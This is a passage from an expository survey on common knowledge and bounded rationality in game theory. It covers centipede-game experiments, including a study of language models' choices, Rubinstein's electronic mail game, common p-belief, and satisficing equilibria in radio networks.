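Dekel and Gul consider common certainty of rationality the most natural assumption for games played in turns. It seems closer to the position of real players, who can be certain of something that is false. But it does not yield the precise prediction that made backward induction attractive.

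### What people do

In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992), pairs of people took turns choosing whether to take the larger part of a pile of money or pass. The pile began at 50 cents, divided into 40 and 10, and doubled with each pass. Only about 5 per cent of first movers took the money at once.

This result shows that the assumptions of Aumann's theorem did not hold in the laboratory, at least if the players cared only about their own money. It does not refute the theorem, which only describes what happens if those assumptions hold. McKelvey and Palfrey suggested that players may think there is a small chance that the other is an altruist who likes to pass. A selfish player then has a reason to pass early on, since an opponent who thinks she is an altruist may pass too. On this account, everyone could be rational, but they would not know each other's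 payoffs. EconPort, a teaching site for experimental economics, also lists simple errors, such as pressing the wrong key, as a possible explanation.

Some evidence supports a role for altruism. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier experiment in which 326 people played one of two six-move centipede games. Those who gave more weight to others' payoffs in a separate task also tended to cooperate more in the game.

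Experience also affects when players exit. Cox and James (2015), in *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment*, had people play ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners. Play moved towards immediate exit somewhat faster than in the original experiment. People can learn to exit early just by seeing how often others do, so this does not show that they followed the backward-induction argument.

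Chess players should be good at reasoning backwards from the end of a game. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, had highly ranked chess players play the centipede game, and 69 per cent stopped at the first move, which is the backward-induction outcome. Every Grandmaster who moved first did so. In the laboratory, chess players who played each other soon settled on stopping at once, but students who played each other did not. When students played against chess players, the backward-induction outcome was ten times as common as among students alone.

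The mixed pairs are the most informative part of the study because the same kind of student behaved differently against a different opponent. With Aumann's payoffs, a selfish Ann who plans to exit at point 3 should continue if she thinks the chance of Bob continuing is above one third. If she expects Bob to exit because he plays chess, she should exit first, even if she knows nothing about his beliefs about her. An immediate exit is therefore weak evidence of common knowledge of rationality.

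In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) got the opposite result with world-class chess players, who behaved like students and almost never stopped at the first move. The same players also played "race to 100" games. In one version, two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. A player who brings the total to 90 can force a win, because the opponent must leave it between 91 and 99. By backward induction, the same is true of 80, 70 and every lower multiple of ten. Many of the chess players found the right moves, but those who did well in the race were no more likely to stop early in the centipede game.

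Levitt and colleagues conclude that the centipede game is a poor test of backward induction. Their comparison supports this, because the winning moves in the race work against any opponent, while the best move in the centipede game depends on what the other player will do. Someone who can reason backwards perfectly may still pass because she expects the other player to pass. Chess skill alone cannot explain the sharp difference in first moves between the two chess studies. To find out which of the theorem's assumptions fails, an experiment would also have to measure what the players believe about each other and how much they care about each other's payoffs.

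The same caution applies to language models. Saponara and colleagues asked eight of them what they would do at each of the six points, without letting them reason before answering. The player who takes gets 75 per cent of a growing sum. If nobody takes, both players get nothing in one version and equal shares in the other. Backward induction recommends taking at once in both versions. GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B chose to take almost every time at most of the points. But GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B probably did not use backward induction, because they passed a comprehension test on the rules less than 23 per cent of the time.

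GPT-5.1 always passed in the version with equal shares, even at the last decision point, where taking would have given it a larger payoff. The other player had no further move, so a mistaken belief about that player cannot explain the choice. Either the model was not trying to maximise its own payoff or it failed to do so.

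## The electronic mail game: what happens when knowledge is almost common

Aumann's argument for the four-move centipede game needs only three levels of knowledge, while common knowledge has infinitely many. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives an example in which no finite number of levels, however large, is a close substitute for common knowledge.

Suppose Ann and Bob can each invest in a joint venture. Conditions are good with probability 0.8 and bad with probability 0.2, and only Ann finds out which. In bad conditions, anyone who invests loses 2. In good conditions, the payoffs are as follows.

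| | Bob: invest | Bob: wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: invest** | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **Ann: wait** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

These payoffs follow a version of the game in Morris and Shin (1996), *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*. A player who waits always gets 0, so a player should invest only if the chance of success is at least two thirds. If it were common knowledge that conditions are good, both players investing would be an equilibrium.

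But Bob has to hear the news from Ann. When conditions are good, her computer automatically emails Bob's, which confirms receipt. Her computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 0.1 chance of being lost, which ends the exchange. Ann and Bob then each see how many messages their own computer has sent and received, and decide whether to invest.

On average, nine messages get through, yet neither Ann nor Bob ever invests. Once the first message arrives, both know that conditions are good. Once the second arrives, Ann also knows that Bob knows, and each further message adds another level of knowledge about what the other knows.

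| What the player has seen | More likely explanation | Probability | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob has received nothing | Conditions are bad | 0.71 | wait |
| Ann has sent one message and received no reply | Her message went missing, so Bob has received nothing | 0.53 | wait |
| Bob has received one message and nothing since | His reply went missing, so Ann has received none | 0.53 | wait |
| Ann has received one reply and nothing since | Her second message went missing, so Bob has received only one | 0.53 | wait |

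In the second row, either Ann's message went missing, which has probability 0.1, or it arrived and Bob's reply went missing, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. She therefore gives the first explanation a probability of 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. Bob waits if he has received nothing, so her chance of success is at most 0.47, and she waits too. Each later row follows from the one above it in the same way, and the table could go on forever.

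Ann and Bob would still wait even if their computers were more reliable. If each message is lost with probability ε, a player whose last message has gone unanswered assigns probability 1/(2 − ε) to that message having been lost, which is always more than one half. This is true even when ε is one in a thousand and, on average, 999 messages get through before one is lost.

### Two generals and a messenger

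Rubinstein's game is closely related to the coordinated attack problem, which Halpern and Moses described in 1990. Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone suffers a disastrous defeat. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. If they insist on never attacking alone, they can never attack, whatever system of messages they use, because whoever sent the last message cannot be sure it arrived.

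The generals' difficulty seems to come from demanding certainty, but Ann and Bob would each accept a one in three risk of failure. Morris and Shin point out that Ann and Bob could do well by committing in advance to a plan in which Ann invests whenever conditions are good and Bob invests whenever he has received at least one message. In good conditions, both would then invest nine times in ten. But if Ann receives no reply, she thinks Bob has probably heard nothing, and she no longer wants to keep to the plan. Bob can foresee this, so the plan fails unless something binds them to it.

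The result also depends on the players' conflicting interests. In another version by Morris and Shin, a player who waits while the other invests suffers the same loss as one who invests alone. With a loss of 2, investing is then best if the other player invests with probability at least 0.4. Ann's probability of 0.47 is high enough, so there is an equilibrium in which both invest once the first message has arrived.

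### Common p-belief

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, replaced knowledge with high-probability belief. A player *p*-believes an event if they give it probability at least *p*. The event is common *p*-belief if everyone *p*-believes it, everyone *p*-believes that everyone *p*-believes it, and so on without end.

Common *p*-belief, like common knowledge, can be checked without following the chain of beliefs about beliefs. An event is evident *p*-belief, the counterpart of a public event, if everyone *p*-believes it whenever it occurs. An event *C* is common *p*-belief at a state if some evident *p*-belief event contains that state and everyone *p*-believes *C* throughout that event.

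We can apply the test to the email game by numbering the states according to which message goes missing, with state 0 for bad conditions. An evident *p*-belief event throughout which both players *p*-believe that conditions are good cannot include state 0, where Ann knows that they are bad. If the lowest-numbered state in such an event is state 4, for example, Bob's second message went missing. Ann cannot tell this from state 3, in which her own second message went missing. She gives state 3, which is outside the event, a probability of 0.53, so she gives the event a probability of at most 0.47. The same problem arises whichever state comes first, so good conditions are never common *p*-belief for any *p* above 0.47, even after a hundred messages.

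A single email with no reply works much better. When it arrives, Bob knows it has arrived, and Ann believes with probability 0.9 that it has. Its arrival is therefore evident 0.9-belief, and it is common 0.9-belief that conditions are good. Ann can now invest whenever conditions are good, and Bob whenever he receives the email, and neither has a reason to deviate.

Ann and Bob could also do better without email. Ann would invest in good conditions, and Bob would always invest, with an expected payoff of 0.8 − (0.2 × 2) = 0.4. The confirmations give both players more information but leave them worse off. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) gives a similar example in which extra information reduces common *p*-belief.

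Morris also shows that common *p*-belief requires more than a chain in which Ann *p*-believes the event, *p*-believes that Bob *p*-believes it, *p*-believes that Bob *p*-believes that she does, and so on, because she may think each of these things likely without thinking it likely that all of them are true. Even if such chains almost always hold for both players with *p* = 0.999, the event may never be common 0.501-belief. Morris's example of this is extremely artificial, since it has about 5 × 10¹³²¹³ states.

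### When behaviour stays close to common knowledge

Monderer and Samet showed that common *p*-belief with *p* close to 1 can support almost the same behaviour as common knowledge. Oyama (2015), in lecture slides titled *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, gives one version of the result. It concerns a game with finitely many players and actions, and an equilibrium in which any player who switched actions would do worse. If the payoffs are almost certain to be common *p*-belief for a *p* close enough to 1, the game with uncertain payoffs has an equilibrium in which the players almost always take the actions of the original equilibrium.

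This works because such an equilibrium can hold even when players have some doubt about what the others will do. Suppose players take the equilibrium actions whenever the payoffs are common *p*-belief. Each then assigns probability at least *p* to the others doing so, and if *p* is high enough, the best response is to do the same. In the joint venture, a *p* of two thirds is high enough, and the single email gives a *p* of 0.9.

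The result guarantees only that such an equilibrium exists. Always waiting is still an equilibrium for Ann and Bob, even with the single email, just as it would be if good conditions were common knowledge.

The restriction to finitely many actions also matters. Morris and Shin imagine two friends who meet somewhere along a street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. They prefer the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet weather, but above all they want to be close together. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is right nine times in ten, so the weather is common 0.9-belief. The first friend's best spot in dry weather is a weighted average of the spots the second would choose after a dry and a wet forecast, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. In wet weather the weights are reversed, so the first friend's two spots are only 0.8 times as far apart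 as the second's. By the same reasoning, the second's two spots are only 0.8 times as far apart as the first's. Each distance must therefore be 0.64 times itself, which is possible only if it is zero. In equilibrium, they meet at the same spot whatever the weather. A more accurate forecast would not change this unless it were perfect.

Morris and Shin concede that the generals would be "exceptionally foolish" to use endless confirmations when a single message works so well. But people cannot always choose how they receive information. Morris and Shin cite work by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme in which each player privately receives a slightly inaccurate signal of the payoffs, and coordination fails in the same way. *Faulty Communication* (Morris, 2000) extends Rubinstein's result to messages with more realistic timing and to groups of more than two.

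### Almost agreeing

Forecasters fare better than investors when common knowledge is only approximate. Monderer and Samet extended Aumann's agreement theorem to this case. They proved that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors are common *p*-belief, those posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.95, the difference is at most 0.1.

Aumann's proof averages each forecaster's posterior over the same public event, but here each forecaster has a separate event. Let *F*₁ be the set of states where forecaster 1 *p*-believes the evident *p*-belief event used in the test, and *F*₂ the corresponding set for forecaster 2. Forecaster 1 has the posterior *q*₁ throughout *F*₁, so *q*₁ is the probability of the forecast event *A* given *F*₁. Likewise, *q*₂ is the probability of *A* given *F*₂.

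*F*₁ and *F*₂ may differ, but at least a share *p* of the probability of each lies inside the other. Let *r* be the probability of *A* in their overlap. Then

*q*₁ = *w* · *r* + (1 − *w*) · *x*,

where *w* is the share of *F*₁ that lies in the overlap, which is at least *p*, and *x* is the probability of *A* in the rest of *F*₁. Since *x* is between 0 and 1, *q*₁ is within 1 − *p* of *r*. So is *q*₂, and the two are therefore at most 2(1 − *p*) apart.

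Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, halved this limit. The equation also implies that *q*₁ and *q*₂ both lie between *p* · *r* and *p* · *r* + (1 − *p*), so they differ by at most 1 − *p*.

Neeman's bound cannot be tightened in general. Suppose three states have probabilities 1/11, 9/11 and 1/11. Ann's cells are {1, 2} and {3}, Bob's are {1} and {2, 3}, and the event is {1, 2}. In state 2, Ann is certain of the event and Bob gives it probability 0.9. Each also gives state 2 probability 0.9, so these posteriors are common 0.9-belief, and they differ by exactly 0.1. Pacuit and Yang have since given a new proof of the bound and extended it to other ways of representing belief, such as Halpern's plausibility measures.

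The forecasters' limit holds under a weaker condition than common *p*-belief. Geanakoplos observed that it is enough for the posteriors to be common *p*-belief if the forecasters ignored some of their information. The proof needs *F*₁ and *F*₂ to overlap on average, but not in every cell. In the email game, good conditions would be common 0.8-belief if Ann and Bob ignored everything they had learned. But the weaker condition does not help Ann, because she cannot ignore a missing reply when she decides whether to risk her money.

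Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, measure closeness to common knowledge with two numbers. An event *A* is (δ, ε)-common knowledge on an event *B* if two conditions hold:

- Each person can recognise some event that differs from *B* by at most δ times the probability of *B*.
- At most a share ε of the probability of *B* lies outside *A*.

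When δ and ε are both zero, (δ, ε)-common knowledge is essentially Aumann's common knowledge. If two posteriors are (δ, ε)-common knowledge and 3δ + 2ε is at most 1, they differ by at most (2δ + ε)/(1 + δ). When δ and ε are both 0.05, this limit is about 0.14.

The new limit is looser than Neeman's. When Pawlowitsch and colleagues convert *p*-beliefs into their terms, δ and ε both equal (1 − *p*)/*p*, and their limit becomes 3(1 − *p*), three times as large as Neeman's. Its advantage is that it applies to any probability space, including those in which posteriors vary continuously. Any exact posterior may then have probability zero, so Pawlowitsch and colleagues work with ranges instead. For instance, if it is common knowledge that each person's posterior lies in a certain range, the two ranges must overlap. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, had already extended common *p*-belief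 to uncountably many signals, so the new result here is the agreement theorem.

The 2026 paper also covers estimates of a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, and people who keep learning from noisy messages. Even when communication is imperfect, if each person can predict the other's estimate with an average squared error of at most ε, the average squared difference between their estimates is at most 2√(ε*V*), where *V* is the variance of the quantity.

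### Do people reason this way?

It is hard to believe that two sensible people would exchange a dozen confirmations and then do nothing. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) imagines the generals telling their queen that seventeen messages were not enough. Lederman also cites several experiments, published by 2016, on close variants of the problem. Many people in them went ahead after a finite number of messages.

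They may have lost track of the chain, or treated a few confirmations as if they had established common knowledge. But Lederman points out that a general who has received several messages could also attack while knowing exactly which link is missing. If the general thinks any sensible person in the other's position would attack, attacking is the best response. Lederman adds that this is hard to dismiss as a mistake people make only in laboratories, because everyday coordination often has the same structure.

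Lederman therefore rejects the assumption that the generals have common belief in each other's rationality. He shows that they can both be rational, believe in each other's rationality to any chosen finite number of levels, and still attack without common belief that they will. In the email game, too, each row of the table after the first requires another level of belief in the other's rationality. If people stop after two or three steps, as many seemed to in the guessing game, they have no reason to wait once more than a few messages have arrived. This explanation fits the experiments without treating anyone as irrational, but it abandons both Aumann's assumption that rationality is common knowledge and the assumption that the payoffs are.

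Another experiment varied what people knew about each other's information. In *You Better Play 7*, Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2012) had pairs of people play thirteen rounds of a game in which a high choice pays off only if the partner also chooses high. After a few rounds, the players received advice to choose the action that leads to the best equilibrium. In one version, the advice appeared on every screen, but it was not common knowledge that everyone saw it. In every version, including this one, people chose the recommended action more often than the control group did.

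Advice can therefore help people coordinate even when it is not common knowledge. But this advice only suggested which equilibrium to play, while in the email game Bob must learn whether investing can pay at all. The players also had thirteen rounds to learn from experience, while Ann and Bob play only once.

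## Penalty kicks and laboratory games: players who are rational only most of the time

Ann and Bob were rational in the electronic mail game and lacked only common knowledge of the payoffs. Real players also make mistakes, and sensible players allow for the mistakes of others. Germano and Zuazo-Garin (2016), in *Bounded rationality and correlated equilibria*, extend Aumann's 1987 theorem to such players. They keep the common prior but replace common knowledge of rationality with the weaker condition that, at every state, each player gives probability at least *p* to all the others being rational. They assume nothing about what irrational players do. In a 2015 working paper with the same title, they called this condition joint *p*-belief in rationality.

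### Why common p-belief is too strong

Requiring common *p*-belief in rationality at every state is no weaker than requiring common knowledge of rationality, for any *p* above zero.

If *p* is 0.01, Ann must give a probability of at least 1 per cent to everyone, including herself, being rational. She knows her own action and beliefs, so she is either rational at every state in her cell or irrational at every state in it. If she gives her own rationality any positive probability, she must therefore be rational. The same is true of Bob, so both are rational at every state, which makes their rationality common knowledge. This argument works even if their priors differ.

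Joint *p*-belief avoids the problem because it concerns only what each player believes about the others. Ann can be irrational and still think that Bob is probably rational. The common prior then limits how often the players are irrational. Bob gives Ann's rationality a probability of at least *p* in each of his cells, so averaging over the cells gives a prior probability of at least *p* that she is rational. By the same argument, Bob is rational with a prior probability of at least *p*. Since Bob's belief about Ann also holds in the cells where he is rational, both are rational with a probability of at least *p*². Whenever both are rational, their rationality is also common *p*-belief. The weaker condition thus lets common *p*-belief in rationality hold most of the time instead of always.

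### Two players who each have an obvious choice

In one of Germano and Zuazo-Garin's examples, each player has an action that is better whatever the other does.

| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: top** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Ann: bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If rationality is common knowledge, Ann always chooses top and Bob always chooses left. Suppose instead that *p* is 0.9, and write TL for the prior probability of top and left, TR for top and right, and so on. Right is always a mistake, so when Ann chooses top she must assign probability at least 0.9 to Bob choosing left. Therefore TL ≥ 0.9 × (TL + TR), so TR is at most one ninth of TL. Each of the four actions gives a condition of this kind.

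| When | The other player must be rational with probability at least 0.9, so |
|---|---|
| Ann chooses top | TR ≤ TL/9 |
| Ann chooses bottom | BR ≤ BL/9 |
| Bob chooses left | BL ≤ TL/9 |
| Bob chooses right | BR ≤ TR/9 |

TR and BL are therefore at most TL/9, and BR is at most TL/81. Since the four probabilities add up to 1, TL must be at least 0.81. When TL is exactly 0.81, the other three are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, as they would be if each player independently made a mistake one time in ten. Each player then gets 1.8 on average instead of 2.

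The conditions also restrict whether mistakes can coincide. Suppose Ann and Bob both choose correctly nine times in ten and both choose wrongly the tenth time, perhaps because they get tired together. Each is still rational 90 per cent of the time, but when Ann wrongly chooses bottom, Bob is certain to make his own mistake and choose right, so joint *p*-belief fails. This is a limitation, because it is not unusual for mistakes to have a common cause.

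Germano and Zuazo-Garin acknowledge that they restrict the beliefs of irrational players as well as rational ones, and they propose a separate minimum *q* for players who are being irrational. But *q* must be above zero. If it were zero, Ann and Bob could choose bottom and right every time even if *p* were 1, because the condition on rational players would never apply.

### Two copies of every action

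In this example, an observer can recognise a mistake from the action alone, but not in Chicken, where swerving may be rational or irrational depending on what the driver believes. Germano and Zuazo-Garin therefore split each action into a rational and an irrational copy with the same payoffs. They took this "doubled game" from Aumann and Jacques Drèze, who used it in 2008 to study the payoffs players can reasonably expect.

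Let π be a probability distribution over the joint actions of the doubled game, and let *u* be Ann's payoff. The distribution must meet two conditions for her, and the same two for Bob:

- For each rational copy *a* and each alternative *a*′, Σ π(*a*, *b*) · [*u*(*a*, *b*) − *u*(*a*′, *b*)] ≥ 0, where the sum runs over both copies of all Bob's actions.
- For each copy of each of her actions, rational or irrational, at least a share *p* of its probability falls on Bob's rational copies.

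The first is the usual condition for a correlated equilibrium, applied only to the rational copies. The second is joint *p*-belief. Adding the probabilities of each action's two copies gives a distribution over the original game. Germano and Zuazo-Garin prove that this procedure yields exactly the distributions that players satisfying their assumptions can produce, which they call *p*-rational outcomes.

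The proof labels each action by whether the player is rational at that state, then follows Aumann's proof in both directions. The only new step is to add up Ann's beliefs about Bob over her cells, which gives the second condition. All the conditions are still linear, so *p*-rational outcomes are about as easy to compute as correlated equilibria.

When *p* is 1, the *p*-rational outcomes are the correlated equilibria, and when *p* is 0, they include every distribution. The set changes continuously with *p*, so Aumann's conclusion is robust. If players are almost always rational and expect this of each other, their play must be close to some correlated equilibrium.

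This result differs from the electronic mail game, where a small chance of losing a message prevented all investment. The argument there starts from a case in which Bob thinks Ann will probably wait. Joint *p*-belief rules out such a case, because nobody ever gives a probability above 1 − *p* to the others being irrational.

An irrational player can be replaced by a rational one with unusual payoffs, so someone who sees only the actions cannot tell mistakes from unusual preferences. Germano and Zuazo-Garin prove that the *p*-rational outcomes are also the equilibria of games in which each player believes, with probability at least *p*, that the others have the ordinary payoffs. Players without the ordinary payoffs are committed to one action because it gives them the highest payoff whatever the others do. The altruists in McKelvey and Palfrey's account of the centipede game are players of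 this kind.

### How rational were the players?

The theorem can also be used in reverse. Given how often people chose each combination of actions, we can look for the largest *p* for which those frequencies are a *p*-rational outcome. Germano and Zuazo-Garin propose this *p* as a measure of rationality.

They apply it to penalty kicks in European professional football between 1995 and 2000, using data from the economist Ignacio Palacios-Huerta. The kicker's payoff is the percentage chance of a goal, and the goalkeeper's is the percentage chance of no goal. The share of all kicks is in brackets.

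| | Keeper jumps left | Keeper jumps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Kick left** | 58, 42 (16.8%) | 95, 5 (23.2%) |
| **Kick right** | 93, 7 (25.2%) | 70, 30 (34.8%) |

Kickers shot left 40 per cent of the time. At that rate, a keeper who jumps left prevents a goal 21 per cent of the time, and one who jumps right does so 20 per cent of the time. Keepers jumped right 58 per cent of the time, so their play was slightly worse than it could have been. The two jumps would have been equally good if kickers had shot left 38.3 per cent of the time.

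To find *p*, we classify as few jumps as possible as mistakes. We count as mistakes some of the right jumps that met a left kick, equal to 1.6 per cent of all penalties. The remaining right jumps met a left kick only 38.3 per cent of the time, so they were rational. Kickers shot left in 40 per cent of penalties, so a kicker who shot left faced a mistaken keeper 1.6/40 = 4 per cent of the time. Kickers' deviations were smaller, so *p* is 0.96.

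Germano and Zuazo-Garin report the following values for this and other games:

| Game | Players | Reported *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty kicks | Professional footballers | 0.96 |
| Matching pennies, symmetric | Laboratory subjects | 0.96 |
| Matching pennies, asymmetric | Laboratory subjects | 0.80 |
| Game solvable in two steps | Laboratory subjects | 0.86 |
| Kreps game | Laboratory subjects | 0.70 |
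| Inspection game | Chimpanzees | 0.97 |
| Inspection game | Humans | 0.70 |

In matching pennies, one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. The economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt raised the first player's payoff for one kind of match from 80 to 320. In equilibrium, the first player should still choose each action half the time, but first players chose the action with the large payoff 96 per cent of the time. Second players should then almost always have avoided matching that action, but they matched it 16 per cent of the time.

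Germano and Zuazo-Garin put *p* at 0.80 for this game and at about 0.25 for uniformly random play. But their definition gives about 0.85 for the frequencies they print and 4/7, or about 0.57, for random play, so the gap between the subjects and random players is smaller than they suggest.

In the game solvable in two steps, the second player has an action that is always better, and 92 per cent of second players chose it. The first player should predict this, and 86 per cent of first players chose the best reply. The other action would have been rational only if the first player thought the second was more than one-third likely to choose the worse action, and this belief is inconsistent with a *p* of 0.86.

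The Kreps game, named after the economist David Kreps, shows how the measure differs from a test of Nash equilibrium. The second player has four options, and 68 per cent of subjects chose the only one that no Nash equilibrium uses. That option was the best reply, because it pays 30 whatever the first player does, while each of the other three would have lost money on average against the actual first players. The measure's value stays near 0.7 largely because about a third of the first players chose an action that paid around 21 on average when another would have paid nearly 60.

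The inspection game comes from an experiment by Christopher Martin and colleagues, who found that chimpanzees played closer to the Nash equilibrium than people did. The chimpanzees also score higher on the new measure. In the human group, the first player chose top 42 per cent of the time. Left was the second player's better reply whenever that figure exceeded 20 per cent, but second players chose right 45 per cent of the time. This doesn't show that chimpanzees think about each other's rationality, because the calculation treats the frequencies of play as the players' beliefs. Animals that had merely learned which choices are rewarded would also score highly.

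Germano and Zuazo-Garin prefer their measure to those from more specific models. Estimates of level-k reasoning depend on the assumed starting point. Quantal response models, in which players choose better actions more often but not always, have a precision parameter that changes with the scale of the payoffs. By contrast, *p* always has the same meaning, so Germano and Zuazo-Garin think it can be compared across games.

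But the same value can be impressive in one game and poor in another. Uniformly random play scores 0.5 in the game where each player has an obvious choice, but it scores 1 in symmetric matching pennies because it is the equilibrium there. We can therefore infer little about the players' skill from a value unless we compare it with what random players would score in the same game.

### When two reasonable people score zero

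Suppose Ann and Bob want to dine together but have different favourite restaurants. If they meet at one of these restaurants, the person who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they miss each other, both get 0. Each expects the other to insist on their own favourite, so Ann goes to Bob's, Bob goes to Ann's, and they miss each other.

Each has chosen a best response to a plausible belief, and their choices are consistent with common knowledge of rationality. But if this outcome occurs every time, the common prior must give it probability 1. Ann must then be sure that Bob is going to her favourite restaurant, and Bob must be sure that she is going to his. Given those beliefs, both choices are always mistakes, so no *p* above 0 fits them and the measure is 0.

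The measure does not distinguish irrational players from rational players with different priors. A score of 0 might fairly describe a couple who had missed each other every week for years, but not strangers choosing for the first time. Germano and Zuazo-Garin therefore treat *p* as a lower bound when a common prior is doubtful. Dropping the common prior requirement can only make actions easier to explain as rational, so at least a share *p* of each player's actions is still consistent with maximising payoffs.

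Joint *p*-belief restricts behaviour much less without a common prior. Ann and Bob could each be 90 per cent sure that the other is rational, and both could be wrong nearly every time, because their beliefs need not match how often the other makes mistakes.

### Trusting some players and not others

So far, a single number *p* has described each player's confidence in the others. *Approximate knowledge of rationality and correlated equilibria* (Germano and Zuazo Garín, 2012), an earlier version of the work, lets *p* differ between players. Each player still has a single minimum for all the others together, so the model cannot represent a player who trusts one opponent and distrusts another.

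In *Uncommon Belief in Rationality*, Shi and Naumov (2024) represent such differences with a graph. Each rational player is a point, and an arrow from Ann to Bob means that Ann believes Bob is rational. Consecutive arrows represent beliefs about beliefs. If there is also an arrow from Bob to Ann, then Ann believes that Bob believes she is rational. If a player is wrong about someone's beliefs, the graph contains a second, imaginary version of that person, with the beliefs the player attributes to them.

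Shi and Naumov illustrate the model with a guessing game played by two adults and a child. Each player names a whole number from 1 to 10 and tries to come as close as possible to two thirds of the average of the other two numbers. Which numbers survive elimination depends on who trusts whom.

| Situation | Each adult may name | The child may name |
|---|---|---|
| All three are rational, and this is common belief | 1 | 1 |
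| Only the adults are rational, and they trust only each other | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 |
| The child is rational too, but the adults do not realise it, and the child knows this | 1 to 5 | 1 to 3 |
| As in the previous row, but the child thinks that rationality is common belief | 1 to 5 | 1 |

In the second situation, an adult can rule out numbers above 7, since two thirds of 10 is 6.7. The other adult does the same, but the child may still name 10. The target is then at most two thirds of 8.5 (the average of 7 and 10), or about 5.7, which leaves 6 as the highest sensible number. Another round lowers the limit to 5, where it stays, because if the other adult names 5 and the child names 10, the target is 5. Although the adults have common belief in each other's rationality, one player whom nobody trusts to be rational is enough to stop their reasoning far above 1.

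In the fourth situation, the child reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that the adults trust the child as much as they trust each other. If both adults name 5, the target is about 3.3. The child in the third situation can name 3, while the child in the fourth names 1, which is further from the target.

The method works for any finite game. In each round, a player removes every action that is certain to do worse than some other action, assuming that trusted players will choose only actions that survived their own previous round and the rest may do anything. Shi and Naumov prove that this process always ends, and that two graphs lead to the same predictions in every game exactly when the same players are rational and each has the same chains of beliefs about rationality. An algorithm can therefore reduce any graph to its smallest equivalent form.

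The graphs can also represent players who reason only a limited number of steps, by giving them arrows only to players who reason less deeply. But an arrow is either present or absent, so the graph must represent an adult who thinks the child is rational nine times in ten as trusting the child completely or not at all. Joint *p*-belief can represent that degree of doubt, while the graph shows only whom the adult doubts.

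## Users of a radio network: players who want enough rather than the most

Players who make occasional mistakes are still trying to get the highest expected payoff. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people often settle for an option that is good enough. They set an aspiration level and stop searching when an option reaches it, which Simon called satisficing. A homeowner selling a house is satisficing if they accept the first offer that reaches a chosen price, even if a better offer would have come a week later.

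Stirling, Goodrich and Packard (2002), in *Satisficing Equilibria*, object that aspiration levels are arbitrary. If the level is too low, people give up payoffs they could have had, and if it is too high, no option qualifies. Setting it well requires first finding out what is possible, which satisficing was meant to avoid. Stirling and colleagues instead call an option satisficing if its benefits are at least as great as its costs and no other option offers more benefit for the same cost, or the same benefit for less. Crandall and Goodrich, in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, describe a learning algorithm that aims for this condition instead of Nash equilibrium.

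The objection matters less when something outside the player fixes the level. A video call needs a certain data rate, and its users hardly notice a higher one. Engineers have applied games of this kind mostly to wireless networks, as White, Rynkiewicz and colleagues (2023) note in *Bayesian Rationality in Satisfaction Games*.

### Cooperation without best responses

In *Satisfaction Equilibrium*, Ross and Chaib-draa (2006) studied players who know their own payoffs but little or nothing about the other players. Each player has a minimum payoff they want to reach. A satisfaction equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every player reaches their minimum, so nobody has a reason to change.

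In Aumann's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if they both cooperate, and every other outcome leaves at least one of them with less. If each player needs at least 2, mutual cooperation is the only satisfaction equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

The players can find it if each repeats their last action when it satisfied them and otherwise chooses at random. Suppose Ann defects and Bob cooperates. Ann gets 6 and keeps defecting, but Bob gets 0, so he tosses a coin each round until he defects too. Both then get 1, so both toss coins. Sooner or later they cooperate in the same round, and from then on neither changes. If they also toss coins in the first round, they take eight rounds on average to reach mutual cooperation. Neither has to know the other's payoffs or think about what the other will do.

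Ross and Chaib-draa report a similar pattern in their experiments. Players who learned this way generally settled on a combination in which no player could do better without making another worse off. This combination was not always a Nash equilibrium.

### Satisfaction without payoffs

Perlaza, Tembine and colleagues removed the minimum payoff from the definition, first in a 2010 paper also titled *Satisfaction Equilibrium* and then in *Quality-Of-Service Provisioning in Decentralized Networks* (2011). For each player *i*, let *f*ᵢ(*a*₋ᵢ) be the set of actions that satisfy the player when the others choose *a*₋ᵢ. A joint action *a* is a satisfaction equilibrium if

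*a*ᵢ ∈ *f*ᵢ(*a*₋ᵢ) for every player *i*.

Ross and Chaib-draa's version is the case in which *f*ᵢ contains every action that brings at least the minimum payoff. The general form does not require payoffs. White and colleagues, for example, describe a dating game in which each person finds some partners acceptable but does not rank them, and is satisfied when paired exclusively with one of them.

If *f*ᵢ contains only best responses, the satisfaction equilibria are the Nash equilibria. Research on learning agents often calls a player "satisfied" only when the player is already playing a best response. One example is the work on satisficing paths, which *Satisfaction Paths in Markov Games* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) continues.

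Perlaza and colleagues simulated two transmitters that interfere with each other on the same frequency. Each had 32 power levels and needed a minimum data rate. When each transmitter maximized its own rate, the second used full power, and the first stayed silent because the interference kept it from reaching its minimum. When each aimed only for its minimum rate, several combinations of power levels satisfied both. Engineers can then look for an efficient equilibrium, in which each transmitter also uses as little power as it can.

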